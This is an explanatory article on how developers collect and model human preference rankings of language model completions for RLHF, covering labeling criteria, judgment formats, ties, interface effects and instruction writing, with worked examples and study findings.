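# Collecting human preference rankings of language model completions: instructions, labeler agreement and rater diversity

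## What a preference ranking is and what it is used for

A preference ranking is a list of several answers to the same question that a person has ordered from best to worst. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect many such rankings and train their models to produce more of what people ranked high. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), took shape between 2017 and 2022 and remains in use in 2026, now alongside other methods. People who rank the same answers often disagree, and the developer then has to find out whether one of them misunderstood the task or whether they want different things from an answer.

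Suppose someone types "How do I get red wine out of a white cotton shirt?" into a chatbot. That text is the prompt. A model can generate many different answers to it, each called a completion. Suppose it generates these four.

| Completion | Content |
|---|---|
| A | Blot the stain, rinse with cold water, soak in dish soap and hydrogen peroxide for half an hour, wash, and check before drying, because heat sets the stain |
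| B | "Rinse it in cold water and put salt on it." |
| C | Two paragraphs on why the pigments in red wine cling to cotton, with no advice |
| D | Put the shirt in a hot dryer first, then wash it |

The labeler, who does the judging, receives the prompt, the four completions and a criterion, which is the quality to rank them on. If the criterion is helpfulness, many labelers would rank them A, B, C, D. If it is toxicity, the four tie, since none of them insults or threatens anybody. The ranking also depends on how the labeler interprets the criterion. A second labeler might put B above A for helpfulness. She may have taken "helpful" to mean "brief", though nobody had told her to, or she may have been thinking of a person standing in a restaurant with a wet sleeve, and her ranking would look the same in either case.

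Rank is also relative. C beats D without telling anyone how to clean a shirt.

### Why developers ask people to compare

Nobody can write a formula for "helpful". *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this kind of problem with a robot that is supposed to scramble an egg. An engineer would have to define "a well-scrambled egg" as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and with a rough approximation, the robot could satisfy the function without scrambling the egg well. The quality of a text is also hard to define. Researchers on automatic summarization long relied on ROUGE, a score computed by matching a summary against a human-written reference. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, called it a rough proxy for the quality they cared about.

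Developers also pay people to write ideal answers and train the model to imitate them, but imitation has limits. Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that this training penalizes an invented fact no more heavily than a poorly chosen synonym. The model also learns to copy the weaker demonstrations. And people can recognize many things that they cannot produce. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, which a person can judge at a glance but could hardly demonstrate by controlling each joint. Lambert (2025) makes the same point about text in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writing that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

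A ranking of K completions contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, because each completion forms a pair with K − 1 others and counting them that way counts every pair twice. Ranking four completions gives 6 comparisons (A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, C over D), and ranking nine gives 36. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labelers rank between four and nine completions per prompt to collect comparisons faster.

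The comparisons from one ranking are not independent. A labeler who settles A over B, B over C and C over D has made three decisions, and the other three comparisons follow from them. If she misread the prompt, several may be wrong at once. Ouyang and colleagues had a related problem in training. When they shuffled all the comparisons together, each of the K completions in a ranking appeared in up to K − 1 separate training updates, and the model had begun to memorize its data after a single pass over it. They solved this by processing all the comparisons from one ranking together, which also took less computation because nine completions then need nine passes through the model instead of 36.

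### From rankings to a trained model

RLHF as Ouyang and colleagues practiced it starts from a model already trained to predict internet text and has three stages. In the first, labelers write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. In the second, labelers rank completions for about 33,000 prompts, and the developer uses the resulting comparisons to train a reward model. This is a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt and a completion and outputs a single number predicting how much people would like the completion. In the third stage, which needs no labelers, the language model answers another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its first-stage version,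 because the reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike anything the labelers saw. Developers can then collect new rankings on the improved model and repeat the second and third stages.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt made by the model being trained. Christiano and colleagues judged it prohibitively expensive to have people provide every score, so people judge a sample of the attempts and the reward model uses those judgments to predict scores for the rest.

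To learn from comparisons, it needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The classic rule comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Each completion has a score r, and the probability that a labeler prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. If the reward model gives completion A of the wine answers a score of 1.5 and completion B a score of 0.4, the difference is 1.1. The formula then gives 1 / (1 + e^−1.1), or about 0.75, so about three in four labelers should prefer A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues noted that chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts who will win.

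In training, the developer knows the labelers' choices but not the scores, so they adjust the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible under the formula. They do this by minimizing a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of each observed choice. In the example, the loss is 0.29 when a labeler picks A and 1.39 when a labeler picks B, and training on a choice of B pushes the two scores closer together. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding ten points to every score leaves the loss unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by convention at the average score of the answers that labelers had written themselves.

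Suppose four people compare A and B and split three to one. The gap that fits best is again 1.1, whether the fourth person misread the prompt or has different tastes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that one judgment in ten was random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one option is clearly better. This caps the predicted probability at 95%. The assumption seems reasonable for a clip of a robot falling over, but it is less obvious that a surprising answer to a question about tone is a mistake.

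To test how well reward models predict people's choices, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers they were trained on and 69.6% of the choices of labelers in the held-out group. Random guessing would predict 50%.

### Where the practice came from

Researchers had trained software on human ratings and rankings well before 2017, mostly on small problems. That year, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the idea up to the neural networks of the time. Their work did not involve text. Contractors watched pairs of video clips of simulated robots or Atari games, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. Training a simulated robot to do a backflip took about an hour of human time. Across the experiments, people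 gave feedback on less than 1% of what the software did.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in 2020, collecting 64,832 comparisons. Labelers preferred the summaries from their model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), trained on these comparisons, to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained by imitation alone, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from the longer summaries that the models trained on feedback wrote, and correcting for length lowered their score by about five percentage points.

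In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from a single task to the full range of prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted. They used a team of about 40 contractors and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that it had made the new models the default for its customers. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the method had fitted the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the labelers and the researchers who instructed them, rather than to human values in general.

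### What human rankings are still used for

In the InstructGPT recipe, the reward model learned from human rankings alone. By late 2026, other signals had partly replaced these rankings. When an answer can be checked, as in mathematics and programming, a program compares it with the known solution or runs the code. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are written lists of what a good answer should contain. A second language model checks the answer against each item, and the results add up to a score. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on these two kinds of reward as a standard stage. Language models also compare answers in place of people. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs between one dollar and more than ten, while one by an AI model costs less than a cent.

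None of this replaces human preferences. Checking a solution shows whether it is right, but, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, a developer may also care about style, consistency or length, and has to decide how much each should count. Human preferences matter most for qualities like these. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* calls them "what we reach for when there is no right answer", as when choosing the better of two poems or the kinder of two tones.

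NVIDIA's models give the clearest public view of current practice. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trained a generative reward model, which writes out a judgement before scoring, and cited recent findings that such models generalize better than Bradley-Terry models. The training data still came largely from people. It combined HelpSteer3, a collection of comparisons by human annotators, with votes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers, and machine-generated safety examples. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same mixture a few months later. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) reported an "alignment teacher", a model meant to be good at chat and well calibrated to human preferences. It was trained mainly by RLHF, using a data mix that included newly collected preference data and a reward averaged over the items of a rubric.

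Other developers rely on human judgement indirectly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented training recipe, includes an RLHF stage but uses no new human labels. An existing open reward model supplies every score. The recipe takes prompts from HH-RLHF, an older public collection of comparisons, but does not train on that collection's labels. Part of the appeal of this approach is its lower cost. Lambert describes a contract of around $500,000 with a data vendor as a smaller one, and expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones.

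According to Lambert, it is not known how the leading companies divide the work between human and AI comparisons. Lambert also knows of no open model, as of 2026, whose makers have released all their human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Many companies gather comparisons from their own users by showing two answers side by side in the product. Some train on the results, while others use them only to see which of two models people prefer.

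Rankings are now also used to train models to write and apply rubrics. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), one model drafts several rubrics for a prompt and another scores two answers under each of them. A rubric earns a reward if the answer that people preferred scores higher. The two models are trained alternately, both to reproduce the human order. *C2* (2026) likewise derives its rubrics only from choices between two answers, and trains the judging model to reject a rubric that looks misleading. So a developer who has moved from rankings to rubrics may still depend on rankings. If labelers took "helpful" to mean "brief", the rubric writer will learn to ask for brevity, and the written rubric will make that look like a deliberate choice.

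## Choosing the criterion and the form of the judgement

Before collecting rankings, a developer has to decide what labelers will judge and how they will record their judgements. Both decisions can affect how much labelers agree, even when they all understand the task and want the same thing from an answer.

### One overall preference or separate criteria

The simplest criterion is overall preference, where the labeler picks the better answer and decides how to weigh qualities that may conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with two completions for the prompt "How to become a serial killer". The safer one refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the more helpful one answers fully and has a better structure. Two labelers can agree on which is safer and which is more helpful, and still prefer different completions.

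Their labelers therefore judged the two qualities separately. They first marked each completion as safe or unsafe against a list of 14 kinds of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse, and a completion counted as safe only if it posed no risk of any kind. They then compared completions of the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. To find out whether the separation helped, the researchers took the completions from their first round and had crowdworkers label them with a single overall preference, leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. Labelers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% on the overall preference. Agreement with the researchers, who checked a tenth of the work, fell from at least 90% to below 80%. (The 90% was also the bar that a batch had to clear to be accepted, so it is not an ordinary measurement.)

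The experiment's first-round prompts came mainly from collections about safety, where helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. Separate criteria would probably make less difference for harmless questions, such as those about wine stains. Crowdworkers also found the separation hard to grasp at first, and the researchers wrote two guides to explain it. The main limitation is that the experiment does not show why people agreed less on the overall preference. Some may have cared more about safety than others, or they may all have been guessing how the researchers wanted them to weigh it. If they were guessing, one more sentence in the instructions might have removed much of the difference in agreement.

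Separate criteria also mean that someone other than the labelers decides how to weigh them. Dai and colleagues trained one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm, then trained the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping average predicted harm below a threshold. The developer sets that threshold without asking the labelers. If people disagree mainly about the trade-off between helpfulness and harm, separate rankings will show more agreement but contain no information about that disagreement. To learn about it, the developer has to collect overall preferences as well.

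A middle way is to put the criteria in order of priority. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators with degrees in science or engineering judged correctness first, and considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when two answers were otherwise tied. These annotators had a reference answer, and the method suits tasks that have one. It is harder to apply when nobody can say which quality should always come first.

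### Criteria that labelers can observe

Some criteria fail because labelers lack the information to judge them. Early in the InstructGPT project, OpenAI had labelers mark whether a completion was "potentially harmful", but dropped the label because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. A toxic paragraph is harmful in a customer-facing chatbot but may be useful for training a toxicity filter. The labelers had little information about the intended use because the prompts came from OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out the models, rather than from finished products.

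OpenAI replaced the label "potentially harmful" with narrower yes-or-no questions, which asked whether a completion was inappropriate for a customer assistant, whether it denigrated a protected class, such as a religious or ethnic group, and whether it contained sexual or violent content. The first question specifies the setting, which the old label had left open, and the others concern the text itself. Two people can still disagree about whether a joke denigrates a religion, but their disagreement is about the joke rather than an imagined reader. However, narrow questions miss any harm that their writers did not think of. The InstructGPT labelers answered these questions in addition to ranking the completions by overall quality.

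### Four ways to record a judgment

The table applies the four common forms to the wine-stain completions from the previous section.

| Form | What the labeler might record | Judgments needed to compare all four | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | A, B, C, D | 1 ordering | Size of the gaps; whether any answer is good |
| Choice between two | A over B | 6 | Size of the gap; whether either answer is good |
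| Choice with strength | A slightly better than B | 6 | Whether either answer is good |
| Individual rating (1 to 7) | A: 6, B: 5, C: 2, D: 1 | 4 | Differences between answers with the same rating |

A full ranking gives the most comparisons for the reading time, but the labeler has to keep every completion in mind at once. Someone who judges pairs separately may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a sign that they were guessing or changed criteria along the way. A ranking forces the answers into a consistent order, so the developer cannot see such cycles.

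Choosing between two completions takes the labeler the least effort per judgment. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this method remains common because it is simple and fits probabilistic choice models such as Bradley-Terry. However, every pair needs its own judgment, so the work grows quickly with the number of completions.

Asking labelers how strongly they prefer an answer adds one decision per pair and helps to identify shaky choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories on a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them repeated some of their judgments without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer again in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of the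 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. The gap is in the expected direction, but with so few cases it could be chance. Overall, they preferred the same answer again in 68.0% of cases. They had asked the questions themselves, so they are unlikely to have changed their choices because they misunderstood what the user wanted. Some disagreement between two labelers must also come from this kind of inconsistency within each person. The researchers trained and tested their model on only the "much better" judgments, which were 291 of the 821 collected.

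Individual ratings need the fewest judgments, and they are the only form that records that C is a bad answer even if it is better than D. But the labeler needs a steady idea of what a 5 means. Ratings also bunch together. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people rated completions from 1 to 7, and about 80% of the completions scored above 4. Two completions with the same rating provide no preference for training a reward model.

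Developers can combine rating and ranking. InstructGPT's labelers first rated each completion from 1 to 7 and then ranked the whole set, so they judged every answer separately before comparing any. The best choice may be different for AI labelers. In *AIR* (2025), models performed best when trained on data from an AI labeler that scored one response at a time, without detailed guidelines.

### Whether ratings and comparisons measure the same thing

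Developers often favor comparisons because they believe people agree more on them than on scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, using 720 dialogues from a public Anthropic collection, each with two possible replies. Their 33 annotators came from a graduate course in computer science. In one condition, annotators rated each reply by itself from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both replies, chose one or neither, and said how much better the chosen reply was. The same two annotators judged each dialogue in both conditions, at different times and in a new order. Dsouza and Kovatchev then converted the ratings into choices by checking which reply had scored higher.

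| Agreement between two annotators | Individual ratings | Choice between two |
|---|---|---|
| Both gave the same answer (first reply, second reply or no preference) | 54% | 59% |
| They did not choose opposite replies | 86% | 81% |
| Chance-corrected agreement (weighted kappa; 1 is perfect) | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Neither form was clearly better. Dsouza and Kovatchev also compared each person's choices between replies with the same person's ratings. The two matched 60% of the time, almost exactly as often as two different people's choices matched. In this experiment, changing the form of the question therefore altered the answer about as much as asking a different person.

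The dialogues that caused strong disagreement also differed between the two conditions, with an overlap of only about a quarter. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the individual dialogue. This may go a little too far, because with only two annotators per dialogue, strong disagreement is largely a matter of chance, and the overlap would be low even if some dialogues were ambiguous. The instructions also deliberately left "quality" undefined, so an annotator may have interpreted the word differently on different days.

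Bansal and colleagues reported a larger mismatch. For 500 pairs of completions, they compared the winners based on ratings of individual completions with the winners based on direct comparison, using a consensus of several people for each method. The results differed for about 59% of pairs. For 45% of all pairs, one method gave a winner and the other a tie, and for only about 14% the two methods gave opposite winners. When both methods gave a winner, it was the same one about two times in three.

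Some of the mismatch arose because 13 people did the ratings and 13 others did the comparisons, and different people would have disagreed to some extent with any form. Still, the two sets of results coincided only 41% of the time, and unrelated results with the same shares of ties and wins would have coincided about 33% of the time. The annotators' explanations suggest one reason. In one example, those who compared the answers chose the denser one because the other seemed dull, while those who rated them separately marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions. Seeing a dull alternative seems to have changed what annotators counted as a fault.

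The form of the judgement also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 completions. When people compared the chosen completions with those of an older OpenAI model, using the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and using the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained one. The comparison-trained model's large advantage had disappeared, and the remaining difference is too small to mean much. A developer who collects comparisons and also evaluates with them may therefore overestimate the benefit of choosing comparisons over ratings.

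### Ties

When two answers seem equally good, a labeler can either declare a tie or pick one anyway. Forcing a choice creates additional disagreement. Suppose two labelers have no preference on the same 20% of pairs and agree on 80% of the rest. If they have to choose every time, they will match on only half of the pairs where they have no preference, and their agreement rate will be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 74%. The six-point drop from 80% comes from the forced choice, not from labelers misunderstanding the task or wanting different things.

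When people are allowed to declare a tie, they do so fairly often. The share of ties was 18% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 20% in the experiment by Dsouza and Kovatchev, and 31% in the comparisons collected by Bansal and colleagues. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) analyzes a collection of 13,952 human comparisons of argumentative texts, in which the share ranged from 14% for logic to 18% for rhetoric.

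The meaning of a tie is less clear. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, the public comparison website, and found that ties concentrate where two models are closely matched, with a median tie rate of 21.1% for such pairs. But *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that ties, which made up 30–40% of the votes in three similar datasets, were about 1.4 times as likely on very easy prompts and on highly objective ones. Ignoring ties improved predictions of later votes by 1–3%. The two findings are compatible, because similar models tie more often and almost any two models will tie on an easy factual question, such as what the capital of France is.

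A tie may also mean that both answers are useless. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* therefore offered "tie" and "both bad / cannot judge" as separate options and told annotators not to force a preference. This seems worth copying, because a "cannot judge" label points to a problem with the prompt or the labeler's knowledge that the developer can investigate, whereas a tie between two good answers needs no fix.

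Ties need special treatment in training, because the Bradley-Terry formula divides all the probability between "A wins" and "B wins". Bansal and colleagues discarded them. Another option is to count a tie as half a vote for each side, which pulls the two scores together. With the earlier scores of 1.5 and 0.4 for wine answers A and B, the loss on a tie is the average of 0.29 and 1.39, or 0.84. It reaches its minimum of 0.69 when the scores are equal. Discarding ties makes people's preferences look more decisive than they were. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found this effect when estimating how far apart two models are, and called estimates without ties optimistic.

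Using an AI judge to break ties is risky. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, when human annotators called a comparison tied but the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

### Which completions to put together

The number of ties also depends on which completions the labeler receives. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) give two examples of prompts that ask for a sentence containing certain words. For "kitchen, sit, table", one model wrote "A man sits at a table in a kitchen" and another wrote "The kitchen sits at the table", so the choice is easy. For "jump, pool, swimsuit", both models wrote sensible sentences, and a labeler learns little by comparing them.

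Boubdir and colleagues tried to find the informative pairs in advance. For each pair of completions, they compared the probabilities that the two models gave to their own words, and sent the pairs with the largest differences to annotators first. For two sizes of Flan-T5, the top fifth of pairs had 54% fewer ties than a random selection. The best reduction was 22% for two sizes of Dolly, and about 10% when they compared Flan-T5 with Dolly. Models from different families tied less often to begin with, so there was less room for improvement. The study aimed to find the better of two models, but choosing dissimilar pairs is also useful for training data, where the completions often come from a single model and resemble each other even more.

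Developers of newer models screen completions too. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a ByteDance model that handles images and text, describes filtering candidates by edit distance (how many characters differ) and similarity of meaning, and balancing their lengths, before showing them to human annotators. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model examined 100 pairs of answers per participant and kept the 15 pairs whose answers differed most substantially.

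Selecting which pairs to label changes what the results represent. Boubdir and colleagues warn that favoring pronounced differences can over-represent some kinds of prompt, and they recommend using their method to decide what to label first, not what to leave out. After heavy screening, a high agreement rate describes only the easy pairs that were kept. Length balancing can also hide differences in what people want. If all the wine-stain answers are three paragraphs long, a labeler who likes brief answers can't show it and will appear to agree with everyone else.

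### Order on the screen and the interface

If the stronger model's answers always appear on the left, a labeler who tends to pick the left answer will favor that model. Boubdir and colleagues, like many others, therefore assigned the two positions at random. It is hard to say how much human labelers need this randomization. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators chose the first reply 43% of the time and the second 37%, probably because the first replies were slightly better. Those replies also scored a little higher when the same people rated each reply singly, with no first or second position.

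*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time when the order was random. This is weak evidence that people have no position bias, since shuffling the responses after people had voted would produce the same figure. There is firmer evidence about AI judges. All three models in that analysis chose the second response more often, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, chose it more than 60% of the time. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* instead favored the first position for every criterion and language. A developer can correct for this bias in an AI judge by asking it twice, with the order reversed the second time, and recording a tie if it prefers a different response, as Bansal and colleagues did. Doing this with people would double the cost, and they might remember their first answer.

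Randomizing the order of completions stops a position effect from favoring one model across the whole dataset, but it does not remove the effect from individual judgments. If two labelers both favor the completion on the left, they will appear to agree when they see the pair in the same order and to differ in taste when they see it in opposite orders. It therefore makes sense to shuffle the order separately for each labeler and store it with each judgment, so that the developer can check for position effects later.

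The rest of the interface may also matter, though the evidence is limited. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) followed six trained annotators at Google who had spent at least six months choosing the best of five summaries on one screen. They then switched to a more readable screen, which let them highlight a word wherever it occurred, and to a new task, ranking as many of the best summaries as they liked. Average agreement on the best summary fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.46, and the work took longer. The screen, the task and the documents all changed at once, so it is unclear which was responsible. Lack of practice probably contributed, because agreement recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations.

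All six annotators wrote that the highlighting was useful, but one of them never highlighted a word. Gooding and colleagues suspect that people may praise a tool to please their employer, and they recommend looking at recorded behavior instead. The recordings also showed that how often annotators changed their top choice before submitting was related to how well they agreed with each other. An interface that logs these changes can therefore help a developer find difficult completion sets even when only one person has ranked them.

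## Writing the instructions

After choosing the criterion and the form of the judgment, a developer has to explain both to the labelers. OpenAI has published parts of its instructions from two early projects. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues published an excerpt from the instructions for judging general quality and the complete instructions for judging toxicity, both from the final evaluation of the models. For the 2020 project on summaries of Reddit posts, OpenAI published the passage that explains what makes a summary good.

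| Part | InstructGPT, general quality | InstructGPT, toxicity | Summaries, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge answers to a user's request | Judge continuations of a sentence that may itself be offensive | Compare summaries of a post |
| Criterion | Helpful, truthful and harmless | Respectful, plausible and non-toxic | Six qualities, from essence to style |
| Rule for conflicts | Truth and harmlessness usually come first | Low toxicity comes first if all continuations are plausible | Qualities higher on the list weigh more |
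| Left to the labeler | Hard trade-offs | What to do with an implausible continuation | How much more they weigh |

### Explaining the task and the criterion

The general instructions begin by explaining how to tell what the user wanted. Some requests are explicit, such as "Write a story about a wise frog." But a user may instead type the first words of a story and expect the model to continue it, or give several film reviews labeled positive or negative, then an unlabeled one, and expect the model to classify it. A labeler who did not know this might rate a good continuation poorly because it doesn't answer a question.

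The instructions then define the three qualities and list examples for each, which provide most of the guidance. "Helpful" means following the user's intention and helping with the task, a definition that few people would dispute but that settles little. The examples are more specific. An answer about football should not assume the American game. A model asked for a polite reply to an email should not invent the user's plans for next weekend, but a model asked for an email to Socrates may make up a context. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should correct the premise, and the answer "It's not totally clear" counts as misleading.

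These definitions would change how some labelers judge the four answers about the wine stain. OpenAI's definition of harm includes damage to property and bad real-world advice, so answer D, which recommends putting the stained shirt in a hot dryer, is harmful as well as unhelpful. A labeler who thinks of harm as insults and threats would miss that. The definitions don't settle whether the detailed answer A is better than the brief answer B. OpenAI asked labelers to mark down answers that are "overly long or rambling", but each labeler still has to decide whether A is too long.

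DeepMind's guidelines for GopherCite, a question-answering model, included the line "answers which make you read less are better". *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), a review of how developers define the behavior they want, quotes it. A labeler who ranked a shorter answer higher because of that line would be following instructions rather than expressing a personal preference.

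The six qualities for summaries were essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style, in that order. Some readers may be surprised that clarity ranks above accuracy. OpenAI also changed the instructions when labelers moved from Reddit posts to news articles, asking them to care less about fluent sentences because the reference summaries for the articles had started out as bullet points.

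### Deciding which quality comes first

In the final evaluation of InstructGPT, labelers were to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. However, they were to prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

When collecting training data, the same project had put helpfulness to the user first. Ouyang and colleagues explain that prioritizing truth and harmlessness in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. They left the resulting design questions for later, since different applications carry different risks and a model might learn to refuse innocent requests too. For the evaluation, they put truth and harmlessness first because that order reflected what they "really care about".

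An invented example shows the effect on a ranking. A tenant writes, "Can my landlord keep my deposit because the carpet is worn? Explain, and write a letter asking for it back." Completion P explains the issue and includes a full letter, but it falsely states that landlords everywhere must return a deposit within 48 hours. Completion Q accurately explains that landlords usually have to pay for ordinary wear and that the deadline depends on where the tenant lives, but it includes no letter.

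| Priority | Ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training: helpfulness first | P, Q | P does both things the tenant asked for |
| Evaluation: truth and harmlessness first | Q, P | P contains a false statement about the law |

The exception does not apply to P, because the tenant asked for legal advice. If the tenant had instead asked for a short history of carpets, and P had got one date wrong while Q had left out most of the history, labelers would have ranked P first under the exception, even in the evaluation.

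The same labeler, with the same understanding and wishes, can therefore produce both rankings. If a developer mixed judgments made under the two rules, the reward model would be trained on one vote for each completion and learn to score them equally. Agreement between labelers would also fall. Suppose a tenth of all pairs force a choice between helpfulness and truth, and two labelers agree on 80% of the others. They agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1, or 82%, of all pairs if they follow the same rule and it settles every conflicting pair, but on only 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, if they follow different rules. Ouyang and colleagues write that their instructions changed during the project, which is probably true of most projects. It makes sense to store the instruction version with every judgment, so that nobody later mistakes a change of rule for a difference of opinion.

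Priorities can also be looser. OpenAI told its summary labelers that there were no hard and fast rules for trading one quality against another and that they would learn how through practice and feedback, so part of the definition was in effect taught in training rather than written in the instructions. For WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answers questions by searching the web, labelers had a list of criteria in descending order of priority. Kirk and colleagues note that the amount of irrelevant information could still move up this list in extreme cases.

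### Trading toxicity against plausibility

The toxicity instructions deal with a narrower conflict. Labelers judged how well a model continued a sentence opening that could be rude, violent or sexual. A model can avoid toxicity by writing something bland that nobody would say next, so OpenAI also asked labelers to rate "continuity", meaning how plausible the continuation would be if they saw the text on the internet.

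Labelers first scored each continuation for toxicity, from 0 to 2, and for continuity. They also judged whether it was more or less toxic than they expected from the beginning of the sentence. Then they ranked the whole set. If all the continuations were plausible, differences in toxicity mattered more than differences in continuity.

Suppose the sentence begins, "My neighbor blocked my driveway again, so I". One model continues with "called him an idiot and took a photo of his car", another with "left a polite note on his windshield", and a third with "the Tuesday of bananas". The first may be slightly more plausible than the second, but both are plausible, so under the rule the second ranks higher because it is less toxic. The third is harmless nonsense, so the rule does not apply, and the labeler has to decide whether it is better or worse than a mild insult. OpenAI asked labelers to use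 their best judgment in such cases, and two careful labelers could easily disagree.

The definition of a toxicity score of 1 also leaves room for disagreement. It covers text that is slightly toxic "or could be considered toxic by some people". If two labelers both find a joke harmless, one who can imagine someone taking offense should give it a 1, while one who considers only their own reaction will give it a 0.

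This document also has a mistake in its continuity scale. The introduction gives the scale as 0 to 2, but the definitions run from 1 to 7. The ranking rule describes a plausible continuation as one that would score 2, which is close to the worst score on the 1 to 7 scale. Most labelers probably guessed what OpenAI meant, but a literal reader could have applied the rule to the wrong continuations.

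### Outside help, ties and unusable answers

A labeler who has to judge truthfulness needs to know whether to look things up. In the excerpt it published of its InstructGPT instructions, OpenAI asks for accurate information but gives no rule on web searches. In Anthropic's 2022 data, crowdworkers often preferred answers containing links that did not work. They had been told to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest, but Anthropic did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Clicking on a link takes a few seconds, but if one labeler does it and another does not, they may rank the answers differently even though both dislike broken links.

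The developer has to say which aids labelers may use and how long to spend on them. These rules should now cover chatbots. A labeler who asks a chatbot which answer is better is passing on a model's preference, though using one to find a source for a disputed fact seems less of a problem.

The InstructGPT labelers had two rules for ties. The ranking screen encouraged them to tie completions of similar quality. The general instructions also called for a tie when two completions were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, and the task did not make clear which was more likely to hurt the user. The stored ranking does not record which rule led to a tie, but a separate "cannot judge" option would have distinguished the two cases. Ouyang and colleagues dropped all ties when they trained the reward model.

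A ranking has to include even unusable completions. InstructGPT's labelers ticked a box if a completion failed to follow the correct instruction or task, but still ranked it with the rest. Keeping the box separate from the rank lets a developer find the sets in which even the top-ranked completion failed. Labelers could skip a prompt if it was too unclear to judge.

Developers need to decide in advance what counts as a failure. Refusals are the hardest case because one labeler may treat "I can't help with that" as no answer, while another treats it as the right answer to a dangerous request. InstructGPT's training instructions put helpfulness first, so a refusal would usually have ranked last, though it could have ranked first under the priority used for evaluation.

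### Testing a draft on a few people

Nobody can foresee all these cases without trying the task. For the summary project, the researchers first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labelers to do the same, and discussed where they disagreed before drafting instructions for a larger group. For a related task, rating summaries on separate qualities, they also had a small group try the draft and added answers to the questions that came up.

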